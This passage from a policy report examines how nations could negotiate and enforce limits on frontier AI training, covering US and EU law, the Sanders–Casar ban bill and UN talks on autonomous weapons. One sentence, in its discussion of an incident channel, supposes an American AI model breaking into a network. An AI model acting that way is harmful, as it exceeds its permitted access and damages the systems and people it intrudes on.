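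The treaty's monitoring system had two decades of scientific work behind it, far more than most treaties have, but the treaty lacked preparation in the Senate. The chemical treaty was in a stronger position there because Republican presidents had negotiated it, the American chemical industry supported it, and the administration had settled most of the conditions with its opponents before the vote. An AI treaty could fail in the same way if its supporters spent years on chip monitoring but never met with sceptical senators.

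### The laws an AI agreement would need

A cap on training would need domestic law on at least five subjects. The table compares the American chemical weapons law with the rules for AI in December 2026.

| Subject | US chemical weapons law | US rules on frontier AI | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting | Companies declare listed chemicals | No federal statute on training runs; California requires reports of serious incidents | Developers notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching 10²⁵ operations |
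| Entry | Owner's consent or a warrant | Auditors enter by invitation | The Commission can demand access to a model, including its code |
| Trade secrets | Exempt from public information requests; owners can sue over leaks | General law against disclosure by officials | Officials must keep them confidential |
| Sharing abroad | Declarations go to the international inspectorate | No specific authority | Allowed with foreign regulators under a confidentiality arrangement |
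| Penalties | Up to $25,000 for refusing an inspection, and life in prison for using a weapon | No federal penalty for exceeding a compute limit | Up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

Inspectors' entry to data centres would raise a constitutional question in the United States. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled that workplace safety inspectors need a warrant if a business turns them away. It made an exception for closely regulated trades, such as selling guns or alcohol. Data centres are not in that category now, but Congress could require sites above a certain size to hold a licence, with inspection as a condition. Otherwise, inspectors looking for a hidden training run might need a warrant, and the operator could move the work elsewhere while they sought it.

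Trade secrets would be a problem even for the incident channel. A federal official who discloses a company's trade secrets without legal authority can lose their job and go to prison for up to a year. A duty officer might therefore hesitate to tell Chinese officials how an American model had broken into a network. A short law could list what an alert may contain and protect the official who sends it.

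Export controls cause a similar difficulty. Under American rules, showing controlled chip technology to a foreign inspector can count as exporting it, even if this happens in the United States. The rules make exceptions for nuclear and chemical weapons inspectors, and AI inspectors would need one too. China's Data Security Law of 2021 bars companies from giving data stored in China to foreign courts or law enforcement agencies without government approval. Beijing could grant that approval case by case, but a general rule would give foreign governments more confidence.

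Penalties have to be large enough to matter. A company spending a billion dollars on a training run would hardly notice a $25,000 fine. A 2025 bill from Republican Senator Josh Hawley proposed federal testing of advanced models and fines of at least $1 million a day, according to Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. Congress has not passed it.

### The White House Accord

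Without such laws, the US government has relied on promises from companies. On 29 September 2026, Trump published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists the signatories as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. The companies made voluntary commitments to internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026).

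On 3 December the companies and the administration's AI task force agreed on deadlines for four of the accord's goals, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). The companies are to hire outside auditors by 31 December. The deadlines for control standards and board reviews are in January, according to Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (2026).

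The audits could be useful groundwork for legislation. If the auditors ask all six companies for the same records, the companies will have to start keeping them in comparable form, and Congress could later make this compulsory. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House is considering turning the accord into binding regulation. For now, companies can abandon their promises, and the accord neither binds American companies that have not signed it nor gives the government legal power to stop a training run.

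### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a much stronger measure, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, on 23 September. It would prohibit anyone from building an AI that outperforms people in most fields or could overthrow humanity. It would also immediately pause work on systems trained with 10²⁵ operations or more (Stan, 2026, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*). The pause would end once a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was staffed and had set clear rules. Developers of advanced AI would then need a charter from the department, and violators could go to prison for up to 20 years.

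The bill would therefore provide much of the second power. Its threshold for the pause matches the EU's threshold for systemic risk, which would make it easier for the two jurisdictions to agree on what to count.

The treaty provisions are less detailed. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that the new department would have to work with the State Department to pursue international agreements banning superintelligence. Sanders and Casar's own summary describes this as setting American policy, with export controls and coordination among allies as other means to the same end. A policy of seeking agreements does not authorize a president to conclude one, so a president would probably still have to bring any agreement back to Congress. Congress also has few ways to make an unwilling president negotiate seriously.

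The bill would ban any system with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", and the first of the six it lists is the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026) points out that the bill's sponsors have said today's models can automate such research. By that description, the bill would outlaw products already on sale. Reason is a libertarian magazine and dislikes the whole idea, but its reading of this clause looks right. A negotiator would have trouble persuading China to accept a definition that immediately made most leading models illegal.

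Casar acknowledges that some people in the industry object to a compulsory pause in the United States without an agreement abroad. Stopping American companies first would leave the government with less to offer in exchange for a Chinese pause, but it can't make a credible offer without the power to stop them. Congress could avoid both problems by passing a law whose limits take effect only when the president certifies that other named countries have accepted the same limits.

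### What the next Congress could do

The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, and its sponsors will have to start again. Casar said on a podcast in November that he wanted a "skinny bill" against AI systems that build better AI, and that he thought it might attract some Republicans. A House discussion draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, is a less dramatic starting point. The *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)*, from the Office of Rep. Trahan, lists definitions of a frontier developer, a critical safety incident and an independent verification organisation, all of which an incident channel or an inspection system would need.

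Democrats will control both houses from January. They can hold hearings and decide which bills reach a vote, but most bills will still need Republican votes in the Senate and Trump's signature. A treaty would need 67 Senate votes, and so even more Republicans. The most likely way to get them may be for Trump to submit the treaty himself, since many Republicans would find it hard to oppose and many Democrats already want limits on AI.

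The EU is further ahead. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models with fines, and it can also share confidential information with foreign regulators. But the Act mainly covers models that companies offer in Europe, so a developer could train a model elsewhere and keep it for its own staff without coming under most of these rules. The Act also excludes military systems and gives the Commission no general right to search data centres for undeclared training runs.

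Congress can write the domestic law without waiting for a treaty. In December 2020 it ordered a phase-down of HFCs, the refrigerant gases covered by the Kigali Amendment, nearly two years before the Senate consented to the amendment by 69 votes to 27. By then companies were already complying with the limits, and ratification required little more of them. A law on AI could begin with confidential reports of training runs above 10²⁵ operations and a warrant procedure for checking them. American regulators could use both even without an agreement with China.

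## Getting a mandate to negotiate

Treaty talks can begin only when countries jointly decide to start them. The talks on autonomous weapons show that governments can prepare a subject well and still not reach that decision. Governments have discussed these weapons at the United Nations in Geneva since 2014, and in September 2026 they agreed on a set of elements for an "instrument", a word that covers both treaties and non-binding documents. In November, the same governments could not agree to negotiate a treaty. No comparable set of elements exists for frontier AI.

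### From informal meetings to a rolling text

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without a person approving each attack. Talks on these weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a framework convention from 1980. Its five protocols deal with particular weapons, such as blinding lasers, and its 128 parties include all the main military powers.

The parties held informal expert meetings on lethal autonomous weapons in 2014, 2015 and 2016, then set up a Group of Governmental Experts open to every party, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. Five years later they still disagreed about whether to regulate the weapons. Their December 2021 review conference ended without binding controls, according to Klare's *Conference Makes No Progress on Robotic Weapons*.

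In 2023 the parties gave the group a more specific task, to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (United Nations, 2025). The Government of the Netherlands' *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62* calls this a "carefully crafted formula". Supporters of a treaty could hope that the elements would become one, while opponents could say that they were not drafting a treaty. The formula made three years of work possible but postponed the main dispute until the end.

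Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the group, introduced a rolling text in 2024. The experts met formally for 30 days over three years. In September 2025, Brazil announced on behalf of 42 countries that they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the text, and a joint paper circulated by the United Nations (2025) called the text sufficient to fulfil the group's mandate. A year later the number of countries had passed 70, according to *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (Automated Decision Research, 2026). The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted 66 parties to the convention among them.

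The experts adopted their report by consensus overnight on 4–5 September 2026. In den Bosch presented it to a preparatory meeting the following week, which an automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, records. The elements cover:

- what counts as a lethal autonomous weapon;
- how the existing laws of war apply;
- the control and human judgement needed to comply with those laws;
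- ways of reducing risk throughout a weapon's life, including a requirement that people can understand its likely effects;
- responsibility and accountability.

In den Bosch called this "a monumental result". Austria's delegate complained that a few delegations had made fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs were gone. Human Rights Watch (2026), which campaigns for a treaty, called the report "significantly watered down".

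Some governments accepted the wording but denied that it changed anything. According to another United Nations transcript, Turkey recorded its understanding that the references to control and human judgement create no new legal standards, and that the group's work should not lead to a binding instrument. Russia welcomed the report but saw no convincing reason for new restrictions, and wanted each state to choose its own form of human control. The experts had agreed on a text but not on its purpose. They recommended only that the parties endorse the elements and decide, again by consensus, what the group should do next.

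### How many states wanted a treaty

In October, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed a negotiating mandate. As Løvold (2026), in *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*, explains, their plan gave the group 25 days in three sessions in 2027 to produce a draft protocol based on the September elements. (Løvold's newsletter belongs to Lex International, an advocacy group that wants a treaty.)

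Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador in charge of the subject at the coming review conference, then suggested a slower timetable, with 15 days in 2027 and another 15 in 2028 (Løvold 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). On 29 October the General Assembly's disarmament committee called on the CCW to "advance to negotiations on an instrument", by 163 votes to 5 with 9 abstentions. The United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against.

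That vote did not mean that 163 governments wanted a binding treaty, and other counts are lower.

| States | What the figure measures | Who counted |
|---|---|---|
| 163 | Votes for negotiating an instrument, which might not be binding | General Assembly committee |
| 130 | States that have signalled support for a treaty | Automated Decision Research, cited by Løvold |
| 98 | States "supporting or open to" a binding instrument in mid-November | Stop Killer Robots, as Jurist describes the count |
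| Over 70 | States ready to negotiate from the experts' text | Automated Decision Research |

The figure of 98 may include states that are only open to a treaty. The legal news site Jurist includes the words "or open to", which the Stop Killer Robots campaign's headline, *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, leaves out. A government that is open to a treaty may still vote against the one on offer. Even so, the Swiss foreign ministry and news agencies reported that most participating states wanted binding rules.

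### What happened in November

The review conference was due to run from 16 to 20 November. The week before, two smaller CCW meetings on mines and other explosives ended without adopting their agendas. Russia would not accept the agendas unless observers spoke only at the end of the day, and it wanted any state to be able to stop observers who became "politicised". Løvold (2026), in *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty*, writes that Russia was targeting the European Union, which had used its speaking time to condemn the invasion of Ukraine.

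Russia objected to the review conference's agenda too. Delegates got around this by meeting informally and excluding the observers. The United States proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines. *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites two EU diplomats who told Politico that Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel also resisted binding rules. France suggested a document with binding and non-binding parts.

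Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, follows the wording through the last two nights.

| Time | Proposed task | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Before the conference | Negotiate a protocol by 2028 | Schialer's starting point |
| Thursday evening | "Negotiate" or "consider and formulate", a "protocol" or an "instrument or instruments" | Brackets around the main words |
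| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" | Mostly to specify and codify existing law |
| Friday night | "An instrument containing binding and non-binding elements" | No longer necessarily a protocol |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" | Legal force left open |
| Saturday, 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" | No mention of negotiating, prohibitions or restrictions |

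The Russian delegation reportedly said it had no instructions from Moscow to accept negotiations of any kind. Governments that wanted a treaty, including Ireland, Brazil, Belgium and Austria, gave way in the final hours because they feared leaving with nothing. Negotiators announced the deal at 4:30 on Saturday morning.

The expert group will work on the instrument in 2027 and 2028 and report back in 2028, and only then will the parties decide its legal form. The conference's Swiss president, Julien Thöni, confirmed that some countries had objected to the word "negotiate" and settled on "elaborate", according to The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026). Thöni also expected the group to work out which weapons the laws of war forbid, although the reference to prohibitions had been removed.

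Accounts of the result differ mainly in what they compare it with. Corriere del Ticino's *Conferenza sui robot killer, per il DFAE è «Un passo avanti significativo»* (2026) reports the view of the Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador had chaired the talks. The ministry called the result a significant step and pointed out that the consensus rule had made an immediate mandate for a binding instrument impossible. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) quotes the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, who called it a "significant achievement" but conceded that the glass could also look half empty. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules. Reports also differ on who was to blame. Løvold's headline names both Russia and the United States, but in his account Russia was the country that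 held out over the final words. CNA's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) also lists Israel among the opponents.

Losing the verb probably mattered less than not having a convention named as the product. In 2019 Russia itself sponsored a General Assembly resolution requiring a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and five years later the Assembly adopted a binding treaty. The autonomous weapons group, by contrast, has to produce only an "instrument", and any party can object both to the instrument's contents and to making it binding.

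The new task still goes slightly further than the one from 2023, since the group must now write an instrument, not just elements of one. The group's preparation also helped, because delegates could spend the week arguing about the mandate without first having to define the weapons. But they lacked the consent of a few governments that expected to gain more from building autonomous weapons than from limiting them. Thirty more days of expert meetings would probably not have secured it.

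### Membership, decision rule and scope

States that want negotiations have to choose a forum, and three of its features matter most. Its membership determines who can take part in the talks and who can obstruct them, its decision rule determines how many objections can stop a proposal, and its scope determines what the talks may cover. The CCW has the right members for talks on autonomous weapons, but its scope is limited to weapons in armed conflict. A and B could not easily use it to extend their cap on training runs to other countries, because most of the runs are commercial.

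A consensus rule gets harder to satisfy as a forum grows. Suppose each of 128 governments had a 99 per cent chance of accepting a proposal, independently of the others. The chance that none would object is:

0.99¹²⁸ ≈ 0.28

In practice, governments do not decide independently of one another. Small states seldom hold out alone, while a major power can do so for years. Consensus therefore protects powerful objectors most, which is a large part of why they attend. Russia told the September meeting that the CCW was the best place to discuss autonomous weapons and that moving the discussion elsewhere would be counterproductive.

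The rule also applies to procedure, as the dispute over observers showed. In many other forums, a majority can settle an argument about the agenda. Yvette Issar of the Quaker United Nations Office, quoted by Løvold, writes that a system that requires everyone's agreement becomes "vulnerable to strategic exploitation", because any participant can gain leverage by withholding agreement. Russia, for example, could delay talks on autonomous weapons over a grievance about Ukraine.

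When a state blocks consensus, others can seek a vote in the UN General Assembly, where no state has a veto. In 1996 India blocked the nuclear test ban treaty in Geneva's disarmament conference, which works by consensus. Australia took the finished text to the Assembly, which adopted it by 158 votes to 3. In 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked a treaty on the arms trade at a UN conference, and the Assembly adopted it five days later by 154 votes to 3.

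Countries can adopt a treaty text by vote, but the vote does not oblige any of them to join. India has still not signed the nuclear test ban treaty, which cannot enter into force without India's ratification. The Arms Trade Treaty was able to take effect in 2014 because it needed only 50 ratifications, from any countries. Russia has not joined it, and the United States signed but never ratified it.

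| Route | Who can stop the talks | Who is bound | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus forum | Any participant | States that ratify, possibly including the main powers | Weak text, or none |
| General Assembly vote | A majority, or a third on important questions | States that ratify | Objectors stay outside |
| Treaty among willing states | Only the participants, under rules they choose | States that ratify | The states that matter most may never attend |

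### The Ottawa process

The landmine ban, the best-known treaty among willing states, also began with a disappointment in the CCW. In May 1996 the CCW's parties tightened their rules on landmines but did not ban the weapons. That October, Canada invited governments that favoured a ban to Ottawa, and about 50 came as full participants. Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, ended the meeting by inviting everyone back within 14 months to sign a treaty they had not yet negotiated.

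Austria supplied a draft, and governments discussed it in Vienna, Bonn and Brussels. Only states that supported the aim could take part fully in the final negotiations, which opened in Oslo in September 1997. The rules allowed a two-thirds vote if consensus failed. The United States arrived late and asked for an exception for Korea, permission to keep some mines that protect anti-tank mines, and a delay before the ban took effect. The others refused, and the Americans left. The conference adopted the text the next day, and 122 states signed it in Ottawa that December.

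The participants gained speed and a clear rule by working without the major powers. The treaty bans the use, production, stockpiling and transfer of anti-personnel mines, and entered into force in March 1999. Its parties have since destroyed more than 55 million stored mines. Some states outside the treaty also changed their behaviour. Legal trade in the mines almost stopped, and the United States became the largest funder of clearance.

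But the United States, Russia, China, India and Pakistan never joined, and they hold most of the remaining stocks. Russia has laid mines on a huge scale in Ukraine since 2022. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland then left the treaty because they feared an attack by Russia, which isn't bound by the ban. ThePrint lists these withdrawals among the difficulties facing the talks on autonomous weapons.

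Campaigners want to repeat the process for autonomous weapons. Shortly before the November conference, Grete Herlofson, who leads the Norwegian Red Cross, urged Norway and others to prepare a parallel process outside the CCW. That might work fairly well, because many countries buy or make these weapons. A ban among 100 of them would have some direct effect and might also make countries that don't join more cautious.

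A treaty among willing countries, like the landmine ban, would work much less well for frontier AI. A country that gives up landmines makes its own fields safer, whatever its neighbours do. If 120 countries without frontier developers banned training runs above 10²⁷ operations, the ban would stop almost none of those runs. A smaller coalition of the places that supply chips and chip-making machines would have more influence, since its members could refuse to sell to anyone outside the agreement. Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands would have to join, and all of them depend on American protection.

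### Where a mandate on frontier AI could come from

None of the existing forums has authority to negotiate limits on frontier AI.

| Forum | Who is missing | What it is authorised to do | What a mandate would take |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance | No UN member by rule, but Washington rejects UN governance of AI | Discuss civilian AI and exchange experience | A new General Assembly resolution |
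| World AI Cooperation Organization | The United States | Promote cooperation, development and common standards | A decision by its members |
| G20, with Britain's Manchester Compact | Taiwan and most smaller states | Make political commitments | Agreement among leaders, then a body to negotiate |
| US–China dialogue on AI | Everyone else | Exchange views on risks and benefits | Instructions from both presidents |

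The UN General Assembly created the Global Dialogue in 2025, together with the UN scientific panel, and the Dialogue first met in Geneva in July 2026. Under the founding resolution, the two co-chairs summarize each session, and governments do not negotiate the summary line by line. The July session therefore gave governments a record of one another's views without committing them to anything.

The next session, in May 2027, could matter slightly more. The resolution also asks the co-chairs to consult governments on "common understandings" about priorities, to inform a UN review of digital cooperation. A sponsor could try to include definitions of frontier AI or support for joint testing in these understandings. The Dialogue could not open treaty talks on its own, and military AI is outside its remit.

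The UN General Assembly could open negotiations by majority vote, as it did in 2016 for a treaty banning nuclear weapons. The nuclear-armed states boycotted those negotiations, and none has joined the treaty. The United States would probably respond to a UN mandate on AI in the same way. China might attend, but it would be very unlikely to accept a cap that did not apply to American companies.

China proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025 and has since founded it in Shanghai. It presented the organisation mainly as a way to share the benefits of AI with developing countries, and also to coordinate rules and standards. Poorer governments therefore have a reason to join that they would not have for a treaty limiting AI. China would also find it awkward to reject a modest proposal from members of its own organisation, such as a common form for reporting incidents.

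The United States is unlikely to accept a mandate to negotiate limits from an organisation that China, its main rival, founded and hosts. The organisation could still prepare terms and reporting methods for later use elsewhere, as long as other countries did not see them as Chinese rules.

**The Manchester Compact.** On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. According to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (UK Prime Minister's Office, 2026), Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a compact on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

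The G20 has the best membership of the three multilateral options. It includes the United States, China, the European Union, the African Union and most other large economies, and is small enough for leaders to bargain directly. But Taiwan, which makes the most advanced chips, is not represented, and the Netherlands, which makes the machines needed to produce them, is represented only through the European Union. In 2019 the G20's leaders, including Trump and Xi, welcomed a set of non-binding AI principles, so agreement on general wording is possible.

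The G20 has no founding treaty or permanent secretariat, and its declarations are not binding, but its leaders can tell ministers or an existing organisation to do the detailed work, as they did with banking rules after 2008. Britain's four topics would suit such an instruction. For example, "independent checks" could become a request for the AI safety institutes to agree on test methods. The four topics do not include a limit on training.

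The G20 also works by consensus, though less strictly than the CCW. When the United States boycotted the Johannesburg summit in 2025, the other leaders adopted a declaration without it. Britain could do the same with the compact, but would lose the main advantage of using the G20. Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a British AI bill, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Britain may therefore ask other countries to agree to independent checks that its own law does not yet require.

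A core group of the United States and China could open negotiations fastest, because the two governments need nobody else's permission. Their dialogue covers the developers that matter most, and it survived the Shenzhen meeting in November. But neither president has yet publicly told officials to negotiate a limit.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty shows how other countries might join later. In August 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union submitted identical drafts to a disarmament committee of 18 nations in Geneva. They left the article on inspections blank because they had not agreed on it. Countries without nuclear weapons then won stronger wording on access to civilian nuclear technology and on disarmament. The General Assembly endorsed the revised text in June 1968 by 95 votes to 4, with 21 abstentions. France and China did not join until 1992, and India has never joined.

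An AI agreement could follow the same order, with the United States and China settling the cap and its verification before opening the text to countries that make chips or host large data centres. Those countries would want something in return, perhaps access to the most capable models or a share in running the inspections. If they were offered nothing, they could reasonably see the agreement as a way to keep them behind. The nuclear treaty caused a similar grievance because its disarmament promise had no deadline.

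A and B could avoid some of the trouble in Geneva by writing a narrower mandate. It might read: "The delegations shall negotiate a legally binding limit on training runs, and the means of verifying it, for signature by 31 December 2027." This wording would set the task, the legal form and the date, and leave the negotiators to decide how many operations to allow. If B asked to put "legally binding" in brackets, A would learn on the first day that they disagreed about legal form, a question the parties to the CCW have postponed until 2028.
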